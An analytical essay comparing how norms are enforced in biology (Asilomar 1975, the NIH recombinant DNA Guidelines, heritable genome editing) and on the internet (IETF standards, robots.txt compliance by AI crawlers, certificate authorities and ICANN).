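Berg chose the participants, about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries. None of them attended on behalf of an organisation. Sixteen journalists attended after promising not to file stories until the conference ended. Most of the talks were technical, which Berg later thought had helped by keeping researchers engaged. Grace (2015) reports this view in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to find out whether the episode held lessons for people worried about AI.

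On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained who might be liable if an organism from a laboratory harmed somebody. By most accounts, his talk frightened the audience into wanting an agreement. The organisers had expected no consensus and planned to present the recommendations as their own, without a vote, but the participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly supported the text. James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted against it.

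The agreement allowed most experiments to resume. It set out four levels of precaution according to estimated risk, and a further class of experiments that nobody should do yet.

### What the 1976 Guidelines required

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met immediately after the conference. It spent a year drafting guidelines, and NIH published the final version in July 1976 after a public review.

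The Guidelines combined physical and biological containment, with stronger barriers for riskier experiments. Physical containment covered laboratory design and working practices, from ordinary good practice at the lowest level to sealed cabinets and filtered air at the highest. Biological containment meant using a host organism that should die outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature required little more than ordinary care, but inserting unsorted fragments of monkey DNA required a secure laboratory and a disabled host, because the fragments might include a virus able to infect people.

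A biosafety committee at each institution oversaw the work there. The RAC took up new or difficult cases and advised the NIH director on changes. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the Guidelines were highly precise and involved real delegation, since researchers could not decide for themselves that an experiment was safe enough.

Laboratory habits before this had been poor. Fredrickson describes virologists working on open tables and sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Many newcomers to the field were biochemists and geneticists with little training in handling germs. Grace reports that Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church count better physical precautions among Asilomar's most important results. This is the best evidence that the episode reduced harm as well as changing paperwork, because ordinary laboratory infections were a real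 danger whether or not recombinant DNA was.

### Why researchers complied

Money is the most common explanation. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, argues for it in his foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir. Most funding for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal, chiefly from NIH and the National Science Foundation, so researchers who ignored the Guidelines could lose the funding they needed to work.

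In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to use recombinant DNA to treat two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. One patient was in Israel and the other in Italy. An NIH committee found that Cline had violated the Guidelines as well as federal rules on human subjects. Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of winning new ones for three years. NIH could punish Cline for treatments carried out abroad because his funding was federal.

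But money can't explain the moratorium, which everyone observed although nobody enforced it. Grace takes that as evidence that informal social pressure can be enough, and it probably can be for a short time. The moratorium lasted about seven months, covered a few types of experiment and ended with a conference. The Guidelines, in contrast, spent years burdening people who increasingly thought them unnecessary. By early 1979 even Singer was complaining that NIH was relaxing them too slowly. People are less likely to keep complying once they stop believing in the danger, but by then NIH could withhold grants.

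The field was also small. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" did this work in 1975, which made it possible to keep things under control. Colleagues who met every summer would have heard about a banned experiment, and anyone who wanted credit for a discovery had to publish it.

Researchers also had reason to fear stricter rules from outside. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted some of the research and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. In 1977 the city required every laboratory in Cambridge to follow the NIH Guidelines, with some additions. Opponents elsewhere asked courts for injunctions, and state legislatures and Congress debated bills. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978. Following NIH's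 rules gave scientists their best argument that Congress did not need to write its own, and Congress never did. Berg thinks legislators lost interest in a ban once they saw the commercial prospects.

### Companies outside the grant system

NIH could not enforce its guidelines on companies that took none of its money. Still, firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to the RAC, which also wrote safety guidance for large-scale production. The committee had always worked in public, so its members had to decide whether to close meetings when a company wanted to protect trade secrets. Fredrickson encouraged them to accept the role of reviewing company proposals until agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could develop their own oversight.

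Grace found that companies apparently always followed the Guidelines, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money to spend on safety. They also had much to lose from an accident, or from a law that an accident might provoke. But Grace's finding might miss some breaches, because NIH could not inspect these firms and a company could have kept a breach secret.

### How the rules loosened

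The 1976 Guidelines had no clear procedure for revising them, so, as Walters explains, a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. Meanwhile, the evidence was proving reassuring. NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, if they infected the mice at all.

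NIH issued its first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978. The secretary of HEW had also pressed Fredrickson to broaden the RAC, which until then had consisted mainly of scientists. In January 1980 NIH moved most experiments using the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* to the lowest level of containment, and it soon relaxed the rules further. By about 1982 the RAC had essentially finished the task the conference had foreseen for it, and local committees handled most of the remaining oversight. Other industrialised countries seem to have loosened their rules at about the same pace.

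Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set research back by two or three years at most. He offers no calculation, and he sat on the RAC, which was responsible for part of the delay. His estimate is still a useful upper figure because he followed the work closely, and the delay is small compared with the decades of research that followed.

The Guidelines faced their most serious threat in 1980 and 1981, when NIH considered proposals to abolish the RAC and turn the remaining requirements into a voluntary code. Several organisers of the Asilomar conference, who had asked for the Guidelines, supported the change. Congress no longer seemed likely to legislate, so the rules were no longer needed to prevent it from doing so. Fredrickson and the RAC's new chair, the former congressman Ray Thornton, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee and still made compliance a condition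 of grants. A voluntary code would have survived only if researchers chose to follow it, and most of them thought the danger was imaginary.

### What remains in 2026

The moratorium ended with the conference, and the Guidelines lost most of their original strictness within about six years, but they are still in force. NIH (2024) amended them to cover laboratory work on organisms with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population because nearly all offspring inherit them. Other federal departments have also adopted the Guidelines. In a presentation, NIH (2026) described them as the foundation of biosafety practice for 50 years. The conference also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world use to classify their work.

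According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, if an organisation receives NIH support for such research, the Guidelines apply to all of its projects of that kind, including those that NIH does not fund. A university therefore can't accept the grants and exempt a privately financed laboratory. The local committees still exist, and since June 2025 they have had to post their meeting minutes online.

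The RAC outlasted its original task but eventually lost its central role. In the mid-1980s it began reviewing proposals for human gene therapy. Its reviews were public, while the FDA reviewed similar proposals in private. An NIH director tried to abolish it in 1996. In 2019 it stopped reviewing individual protocols and became a broader panel on new biotechnology called NExTRAC, as BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics* (2019) reported. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, later reposted a news story saying that the current NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had emailed the members that he was ending the panel. In August 2026 NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* still described the panel in the present tense.

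NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines. It published a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October, and the existing text applies until a final version takes effect. A comparison by NIH (2026) lists the main changes, including these:

| Subject | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Biomedical laboratory work that may endanger human health and involves disease agents, toxins or genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants |
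| Lowering containment | The local committee needs NIH's approval | The local committee decides for less dangerous agents, and NIH approves initial requests for the two most dangerous groups |
| Approval by one or a few committee members | Not allowed | Allowed for listed types of lower-risk work |
| Accident reports | The public can request those that NIH receives | The institution must post all of them on its website |

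The draft still ties compliance to funding. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), compliance would be a condition of every award and would extend to unfunded projects at any institution that receives NIH money. The agency also asked how to encourage voluntary compliance elsewhere, so the gap that the RAC faced with Genentech remains and is probably wider now. According to NIH figures that Walters quotes, federal spending on health research roughly doubled between 1986 and 1995, from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry's spending tripled from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion.

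The government has gone beyond the Guidelines for some of the most alarming experiments. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes a separate federal policy that prohibits "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. NIH has paused projects that may fall under that policy.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. They drafted separate statements but reached no common conclusion. The organisers called the statements "entreaties" so that people could endorse one without accepting every word. An entreaty needed the support of only a tenth of the participants, and 27 passed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes their subjects, which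 include biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and AI in biology.

In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), the zoologist and historian Matthew Cobb, who attended, attributes the difference to ambition. The 1975 meeting had one limited aim, which a vote could settle, while the participants in 2025 also disagreed about political questions. Two of the entreaties dealt with genetic engineering for conservation, and both only set out the arguments on each side.

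The follow-up also differed, because in 1975 the RAC met at once to start turning the conference's recommendations into rules, whereas in 2025 the organisers archived the entreaties in Rice's library as a reference for scholars and policymakers. One example from the discussions shows how much harder control has become. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put the data back and posted the resulting model online. Rice University concludes that such precautions fail without shared and enforceable norms. NIH can enforce its norms on laboratories that need its grants, but an anonymous user may not need a grant.

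### Objections to the usual story

Asilomar's admirers present it as a model of scientists governing themselves responsibly, while its critics object first that the participants discussed too little. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), wrote that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends". The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Cobb adds that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme at the time. He also recounts that Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the meeting, that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly sought a patent on a central technique. If the patent application had become public, the scientists' restraint might have looked like a way of protecting a business.

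Berg and David Baltimore, another of the organisers, defend the narrow agenda as the reason the meeting succeeded. They are probably right, because researchers could agree on how to contain a bacterium far more easily than on whether anyone should alter human heredity. But the narrow agenda also meant that the agreement gave no guidance on the excluded subjects, and the Guidelines did not cover human gene therapy until a decade later.

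Public interest groups were not included in the meeting either. A few lawyers and ethicists spoke and journalists attended, but almost everyone who voted had a career interest in the research continuing. Pollack later admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had affected his own work. In 2025 campaigners and academics renewed the complaint in an open statement, which GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) summarised as a demand that scientists not regulate themselves. *Taking responsibility*, an article for the anniversary, argues that this kind of self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has caused distrust in the long run.

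The angry town meetings of 1976 and 1977 support that argument. Yet the controversy died down after NIH opened the RAC's meetings and records to the public and appointed members from outside science. These changes made the lasting arrangement much less exclusive than the original conference.

The danger also turned out to be exaggerated. Grace concludes that the hazards the conference set out to prevent were close to non-existent. She adds that the supposedly disabled bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, so the precautions would have worked less well than expected in a real emergency. Watson had heckled the meeting, objecting that nobody could even measure the risks. Walters replies to this sort of criticism that some caution was reasonable because scientists in 1975 had no firm basis for an estimate. The caution could have been reasonable even though the danger was exaggerated,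 since sensible precautions against unlikely disasters usually look unnecessary afterwards.

The absence of danger also helps explain why the Guidelines lasted, because it let NIH keep its rules acceptable by relaxing them every few years. Nobody knows whether researchers would have obeyed stricter rules if the evidence had called for them. Grace notes that the conference did put some experiments off limits, but she doubts that it would have stopped a large part of the field because of a moderate risk. A few years' delay is weak evidence that scientists would permanently give up a promising line of work.

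Finally, much of the history comes from people who took part and were pleased with the result. Fredrickson ran NIH, Walters served on the RAC, and Grace relied partly on the recollections of Berg and Baltimore. But Grace also reports Cohen and Boyer's claim that the atmosphere at Asilomar was so unpleasant that people were afraid to vote as they wished. The organisers also edited the statement again after the vote. The existence of the Guidelines, the Cline penalties and the relaxations are on the public record. Claims of universal compliance are less certain, since researchers who broke the rules undetected would have had no reason to say so.

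### Heritable genome editing, where no funder had control

Many groups have since tried to repeat Asilomar, including the AI researchers who met there to agree on principles in 2017. Berg doubts that the method works well for other subjects. He and Baltimore think it suits questions that scientists can answer with evidence, and that stem-cell research was a poor candidate because people disagreed about the moral status of embryos. Berg also thinks publicly funded scientists need to find common cause with the public before commercial interests arrive. They were just early enough in 1975, when the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recorded that the new techniques had no practical application yet.

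Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change, doesn't meet the first of Berg's conditions. In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on it in Washington, with Baltimore as chair. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use it to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus that its use was appropriate. They didn't say who would decide when that consensus existed. NIH had already refused to fund the editing of human embryos, but no single funder paid for most of this research worldwide.

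In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators later reported that he had raised the money himself and evaded oversight. The threat of losing a grant from NIH or another endorser of the 2015 statement would have done little to deter him.

NIH's rules did not stop Cline from going ahead with his experiment. But NIH could punish him under guidelines it already had, and other researchers who depended on its grants could see the consequences. The academies had no comparable power over He. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. Cobb notes that heritable editing is now illegal in most countries.

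## Internet norms and why operators follow them

NIH can enforce its guidelines because laboratories need its grants. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that let computers on different networks exchange data, has nothing comparable to withhold. It began as a small meeting of engineers in 1986 and has no formal members, and laws rarely require anyone to use its standards. Network operators and software makers have still followed the main ones for decades, mostly because they would cut themselves off if they didn't. Breaking other internet norms doesn't automatically cut anyone off, so some of those norms rely on a gatekeeper to enforce them and others rely on goodwill.

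### How the IETF writes a standard

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, a public working document that expires after about six months unless its authors replace it. If a working group adopts the draft, participants argue over it on an open mailing list and at meetings. When the group's chair thinks the main questions are settled, they issue a last call for objections, and a steering group reviews the result. An editor then publishes it as a numbered document in the Requests for Comments (RFC) series, which began in 1969. Nobody alters an RFC after publication. Engineers revise one by writing a new RFC that marks the old one as obsolete, so a manufacturer can state exactly which version its product follows. Some RFCs contain only information or advice and are not standards.

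The computer scientist David Clark summed up the method of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains both halves of the phrase. Running code means working software counts for more than a design on paper. Rough consensus means a group can go ahead despite a continuing objection, but only after considering it and giving a reason for overriding it.

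Resnick illustrates this with two imaginary disputes. In the first, a hundred people want to publish a protocol, and a few object that it will congest the network and cannot slow down when it does. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus, however large the majority. In the second, an engineer who has lost the argument for a favourite algorithm recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to post messages supporting it. The chair asks whether they have anything new to add and gets no reply, so the handful of experts who did the work can prevail over the hundred.

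The IETF could not easily hold votes because it has no members, and so no clear way to decide who could vote. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support without a count.

Resnick was describing an ideal, and complained that chairs increasingly treated the loudest hum as the decision. But the ideal suits an organisation that can't make anyone use its standards. Engineers who lose a vote can go back to their companies and build something else, so an unanswered technical objection is an early warning that part of the industry may not use the standard.

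The IETF has to correct rules that operators ignore. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to share which addresses they can reach. The protocol's 2006 standard required a network that received a malformed update to reset its session with the sender, which meant dropping every route it had learned from that neighbour. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) reports that many operators did something milder, such as treating only the affected route as withdrawn. In 2015 a new RFC documented this practice and gave precise rules for different kinds of error. The standard stayed relevant because the IETF brought it closer to what operators were already doing.

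### Why a network that departs harms itself first

Suppose that 100 networks of equal size exchange messages in one format, with the recipient's address first and the sender's second. If one network reverses the order, the other 99 can no longer deliver its messages. It loses all 99 partners, while each of the others loses one and keeps 98. Nobody has to detect a violation or agree on a punishment, and the network can reconnect at any time by returning to the common format. Guzman and Meyer expect compliance without threats in coordination cases like this one.

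Shared protocols constrain small networks much more reliably than dominant ones, because a network that switches to an incompatible format cuts its users off from everyone else. If the departing network has a share *s* of all users, its users lose contact with the remaining 1 − *s*, while everyone else loses contact with *s*. At 1 per cent, the departing users lose 99 per cent of the people they could reach, and the others lose 1 per cent. At 60 per cent, the departing users lose 40 per cent and the others lose 60, so the others may have to adopt the new format.

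The need to stay compatible with other networks protects a standard only after most people have adopted it. The IETF has published thousands of RFCs, and many never came into wide use. Those that did can be hard to replace, even with something better. In the 1990s, the IETF specified IPv6, a version of the Internet Protocol with far more addresses, because the old version was going to run out. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users connect with IPv6, since a network that adopts it early must still support the old version to reach everybody else.

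Other IETF recommendations don't benefit the networks that follow them. An RFC from 2000 recommends that operators block outgoing traffic with a forged sender address, which attackers use to flood a victim with replies to requests the victim never made. A network that installs the filter bears the cost, but the benefit goes mostly to others. Its own connections work equally well without the filter, and many networks still don't have one. The same organisation issued this recommendation by the same procedure as standards that nearly everyone follows, but networks face no penalty for ignoring it.

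### How engineers came to reject part of Postel's rule

Jon Postel edited the RFC series for almost three decades. His best-known advice, which he put into the Internet Protocol specification in 1980, was to be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. He expected programmers to read an imperfect specification in different ways, and programs that tolerated these differences could still communicate. Many engineers credit the rule with much of the internet's early success.

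Thomson and Schinazi argue that tolerating faulty messages causes trouble later. If existing software accepts them, a new product that sends them will appear to work, and its makers will have no reason to fix it. Once the product is common, everyone else has to accommodate the fault. Their example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some widely used servers broke off the connection if a browser's opening message ended with an empty field, which the standard allowed. There were too many of these servers to ignore, so browser makers had to rearrange their messages.

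In the example of the 100 networks, a recipient that accepts faulty messages removes the penalty for departing from the standard. Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable outcomes. If most existing software is strict, a faulty newcomer fails at once and its makers correct it. If most is lenient, newcomers copy the leniency and the faults become permanent. Thomson and Schinazi recommend keeping specifications up to date and, where a specification is clear, rejecting messages that violate it and explaining the error.

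This change of mind was slow and public. In March 2018 Thomson, then at Mozilla, was circulating a personal draft, *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, with "postel-was-wrong" in its file name. The draft already argued that the rule helped programs work together but damaged protocols in the long run (Thomson, 2018). Five years later it became RFC 9413, with a milder title, published by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the IETF's technical direction. The RFC keeps the parts of Postel's rule about surviving bugs and attacks. It also concedes that strictness makes little sense for devices that nobody can update. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous" because some engineers doubted that the advice applied so widely.

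RFC 9413 is only advice, so it did not repeal anything. But organisations rarely publish reasons for giving up part of their most famous principle, as the IETF did here and NIH did when experimental evidence led it to relax its containment rules. The IETF could do this because it still existed, its participants still used the protocols, and it had a routine procedure for replacing old texts.

### Robots.txt and the end of a bargain

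In 1994, crawlers (automated programs that collect web pages) were overwhelming a site run by Martijn Koster. He proposed that each site publish a small text file, robots.txt, listing the parts that crawlers should avoid. One line might name a crawler and another might read "Disallow: /private/". A crawler that follows the rules reads this file before visiting other pages. Illyes explains in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that search engines and other crawler operators adopted the method, which was an informal standard for more than 20 years.

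The IETF published a formal version in 2022 as RFC 9309. Three of its four authors worked at Google, and Koster was the other. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) settled details that programmers had handled differently, such as what a crawler should do when it can't obtain the file. If the file does not exist, the crawler may visit everything, but if the server is broken, it must assume that the whole site is off limits. The standard uses "MUST" for many steps, but its introduction presents obeying the rules as a request and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". Listing a secret page in the file also shows strangers where to find it, so a site that needs real protection should use a password or something similar.

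A crawler that ignores robots.txt can still fetch pages, because the server sends them as usual. Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track people across the web, had the same weakness. But robots.txt worked reasonably well for search. Search engines needed pages to index and site owners wanted visitors, so both had reason to cooperate. The file also helped crawlers avoid useless pages. A search company that ignored it would have gained little and annoyed the people whose pages it depended on.

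AI developers began collecting web text on a large scale, first to train models and then to answer users' questions from current pages. Site owners used the file they already had to restrict AI crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for that file, reports that such restrictions were almost absent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5 per cent of the text in the web collections examined, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

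Most figures on whether crawlers obey come from TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers. TollBit (2025) published the first two figures in this table. The third comes from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* and the fourth from PPC Land, both reporting later TollBit data.

| Period | What TollBit counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last quarter of 2024 | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% |
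| Second quarter of 2025 | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 13.26% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | AI bot scrapes that bypassed robots.txt | 30% |
| First half of 2026 | Identified AI page fetchers that reached disallowed pages on European sites | About 15% |

The last row counts something else and covers only Europe, so it does not show an improvement. The 30 per cent figure is also uncertain, since WIRED gave 13 per cent for the same quarter. TollBit sells a system for charging bots, so it benefits when publishers believe robots.txt has failed, and its customers are not a random sample of the web. The company's regional comparisons also need care. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* covers data from 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, and notes that neither Cloudflare nor the security company DataDome found the same gap between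 Europe and North America. The rise from late 2024 to mid-2025 is the most reliable part of the series, because TollBit published both figures together as the same measure.

Part of the disagreement is over which programs robots.txt covers. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User program opens web pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. In late 2025, 42 per cent of its scrapes reached sites that had explicitly blocked it, according to Digiday. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply because a person started the request. PPC Land traces this position to December 2025, when OpenAI removed a promise of compliance from its documentation for ChatGPT-User. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, and Google said in March 2026 that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever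 the operator's policy.

OpenAI's distinction has some basis, since an ordinary browser doesn't check robots.txt either when a person opens a page. But RFC 9309 defines crawlers simply as automated clients, and the site owner's problem is the same whoever started the request. The disputed requests also make up a growing share of the traffic. TollBit found that crawls for training fell by about 15 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by bots that fetch pages to answer questions rose by about 33 per cent.

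The old incentive was an exchange of pages for visitors, but AI companies send few visitors back. Google sent publishers an average of 678 human visitors for each one from an AI application, according to TollBit data in Digiday. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* compares how many pages each company's bots collected with how many visitors it sent back. In July 2025 the ratio was 38,000 to one for Anthropic, down from 286,000 to one in January, and 194 to one for Perplexity. Referrals therefore can't explain Anthropic's stated policy of obeying robots.txt. Reputation and fear of lawsuits may matter more.

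Search has moved in the same direction. In a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults, which *terms.txt* summarises, people clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of Google searches that produced an AI summary and 15 per cent of those that didn't. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and they may appear for different kinds of question.

An AI company can now use a page to improve an answer without keeping the site owner's goodwill. Obeying robots.txt makes the company's product worse, and the owner has little to threaten it with. Violations are also becoming harder to detect. TollBit describes services that rent out automated browsers that look like human visitors in a site's logs, so a publisher may not know who is responsible. Site owners also risk losing traffic when they use the file. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked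 AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land.

Websites still use robots.txt and its vocabulary, even as compliance weakens. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, found the file on 75.8 per cent of 11,100 popular landing pages in 2026. The norm now also has some formal backing through the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is itself voluntary but commits signatories to follow robots.txt when they crawl for training data.

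### The replacement and the private gate

The IETF chartered a working group on AI preferences in January 2025. It aimed to let site owners express preferences about how their content is used, such as for training, and not only about whether crawlers may visit. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) recounts that the group expected to deliver its specifications that September, but that the last call drew a response the organisers had not anticipated. According to notes from a later IETF meeting, the group failed to reach consensus and decided to cut contentious terms and aim for a minimum that could work.

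The IETF's AI Preferences group needs two documents, one defining a vocabulary of preferences and one explaining how to attach them to web content. Its page, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, listed August 2026 as the target for both, although the draft on attachment had expired. That month, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS".

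The delay comes partly from the procedure that Resnick defends, because a chair can't overrule a serious objection by majority vote. But finishing the standard wouldn't solve the incentive problem. The group has ruled out technical enforcement, so site owners could state their wishes more precisely, but companies could still ignore them.

Cloudflare offers enforcement instead. Its network, which more than 20 per cent of web domains use, sits between their servers and visitors and can block a bot before it reaches a page. The company has a reason to advertise this, since automated traffic brings it customers. Fortune (2026) reports that bots made 57.5 per cent of webpage requests in June 2026 by Cloudflare's count, though security firms measure bot traffic differently and disagree about when it overtook human traffic.

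On 15 September 2026 Cloudflare began blocking crawlers that gather training data or act for users from pages with advertisements. The block is the default for domains new to its service. According to PPC Land, if a customer blocks training, Cloudflare now also blocks altogether any crawler that gathers pages for both search and training, and it named Google's and Microsoft's among those affected. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* calls network-level controls "far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt". That is a sales claim, and disguised browsers may still get through. Still, losing access to a fifth of web domains directly harms a crawler operator, and robots.txt never imposed such a penalty.

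### How browsers enforce the rules for certificates

Web encryption has relied on gatekeepers for much longer. When a browser connects to a bank, it needs evidence that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank's domain. Certificate authorities, which are companies or non-profits, check who controls a domain and issue a signed certificate. Each major browser uses a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. If an authority isn't on the list, visitors to its customers' sites see a security warning.

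Certificate authorities and browser makers formed the CA/Browser Forum in 2005. In 2011 the Forum adopted its Baseline Requirements, which set out how authorities must check applicants, what each certificate must contain and how quickly authorities must revoke a faulty one. The Forum cannot fine an authority or close it down, but browser makers require compliance as a condition of staying on their lists of trusted authorities. Each browser maker decides separately which authorities to remove.

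Entrust, a long-established American company, lost its place among trusted certificate authorities in 2024. In March it disclosed that it had issued about 26,000 certificates without the link to its policies that the rules then required. Nobody could use the omission to impersonate a website, but the rules still required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. It initially declined, arguing that revocation would disrupt customers without improving security. It also kept issuing faulty certificates after learning of the problem.

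Engineers from browser makers and other certificate authorities questioned Entrust in Mozilla's public bug tracker, where authorities report their own errors. In May Mozilla compiled a list of Entrust's recent incidents and asked for a plan to prevent more, but found the answer inadequate. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from the autumn, citing a pattern of failures over several years and broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple followed with similar dates.

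Chrome continued to accept certificates that Entrust had issued before the cutoff until they expired, so customers had months to find another supplier. The decision mainly hurt Entrust, which could no longer use its own roots to issue new certificates for sale that Chrome would accept. It first resold another authority's certificates, then sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in early 2025.

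Entrust's original mistake was trivial, which makes the case good evidence that certificate authorities follow the rules because of the penalty for breaking them. Browser makers can't watch every authority check every applicant, so they treat prompt reporting and revocation as signs that an authority will also behave well when an error is dangerous. That reasoning is sensible, but the case doesn't show whether removing Entrust prevented any fraud.

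Browser makers have leverage that a site owner with a robots.txt file lacks, because certificate authorities need browsers to accept their certificates. They also have a reason to use it, since users who lose money to a false website may blame the browser. This gives a few companies a great deal of power over the certificate authorities. In 2019 most of the certificate authorities that voted rejected a proposal to limit new certificates to about a year. Apple announced in early 2020 that its software would enforce roughly that limit anyway, and Google and Mozilla adopted it too. When Apple later proposed cutting the maximum in stages to 47 days by 2029, the Forum approved the plan in April 2025 with no votes against. The authorities had good technical reasons to agree, since short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key, but they had also learned that browser makers could impose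 a limit without their consent.

### Who speaks for the internet

Domain names need a single coordinator at the top, because if two organisations both assigned .org names, the same address could lead to different websites. The coordinator is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998. It signs contracts with the companies that run endings such as .com, which make many of its policies legally binding on them. Network operators have no comparable obligation to use ICANN's master list. They use it, as they use a common message format, because an operator that switched to a rival would risk losing contact with the rest of the internet.

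Until 2016 ICANN managed the list under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, and other governments objected to one country's special role. At a UN summit in 2005, governments agreed on the Tunis Agenda, a non-binding text that describes internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". That phrase left open who should decide when the groups disagree. The text also stated that all governments should have an equal role, which some read as a call to end American oversight. It left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that could discuss any topic but had no power to make decisions.

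Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made the arrangement harder to defend, and in March 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give up its role. It would accept only a replacement that neither governments nor an intergovernmental organisation controlled. ICANN's participants spent two years designing one. It lets groups representing businesses, users, technical bodies and governments jointly reject budgets or remove directors. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

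Domain names kept working as before. This is fairly strong evidence that operators had been following ICANN because everyone else did, not because the American government backed it. The Tunis text also lasted, in a sense. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of the summit, reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, though this does not ensure that the forum will influence conduct.

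Critics call this system rule by incumbents, and they have good evidence. Anyone can join a working group, but following one for years takes time, expertise and travel money, which a large company can supply more easily than a small charity or a poor country's ministry. ICANN gets most of its income from fees on domain registrations, so the industry it oversees also funds it. In 2019 it removed limits on the price of .org names, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. A private equity firm soon tried to buy the non-profit company that runs .org. ICANN refused consent in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to, which suggests that state law protected users at least as well as ICANN's own procedures.

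The less a network needs the others, the less a common protocol restrains it, so the largest companies face the weakest penalty for departing from one. Google helped write the standard for robots.txt and later exempted a class of its own traffic. Apple imposed a rule that its partners had voted down. Resnick's insistence on answering objections gives outsiders some protection while a group is drafting a standard, but much less once a dominant company has released its product.

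Governments also disagree with each other, which is a problem for critics who want them to take over. In 2012 a UN conference in Dubai revised a telecommunications treaty that touched on spam and network security. The United States and most European countries refused to sign, fearing more state control of the internet. The existing system favours large companies, but it has kept one set of names and protocols working across countries that could not agree on a treaty.

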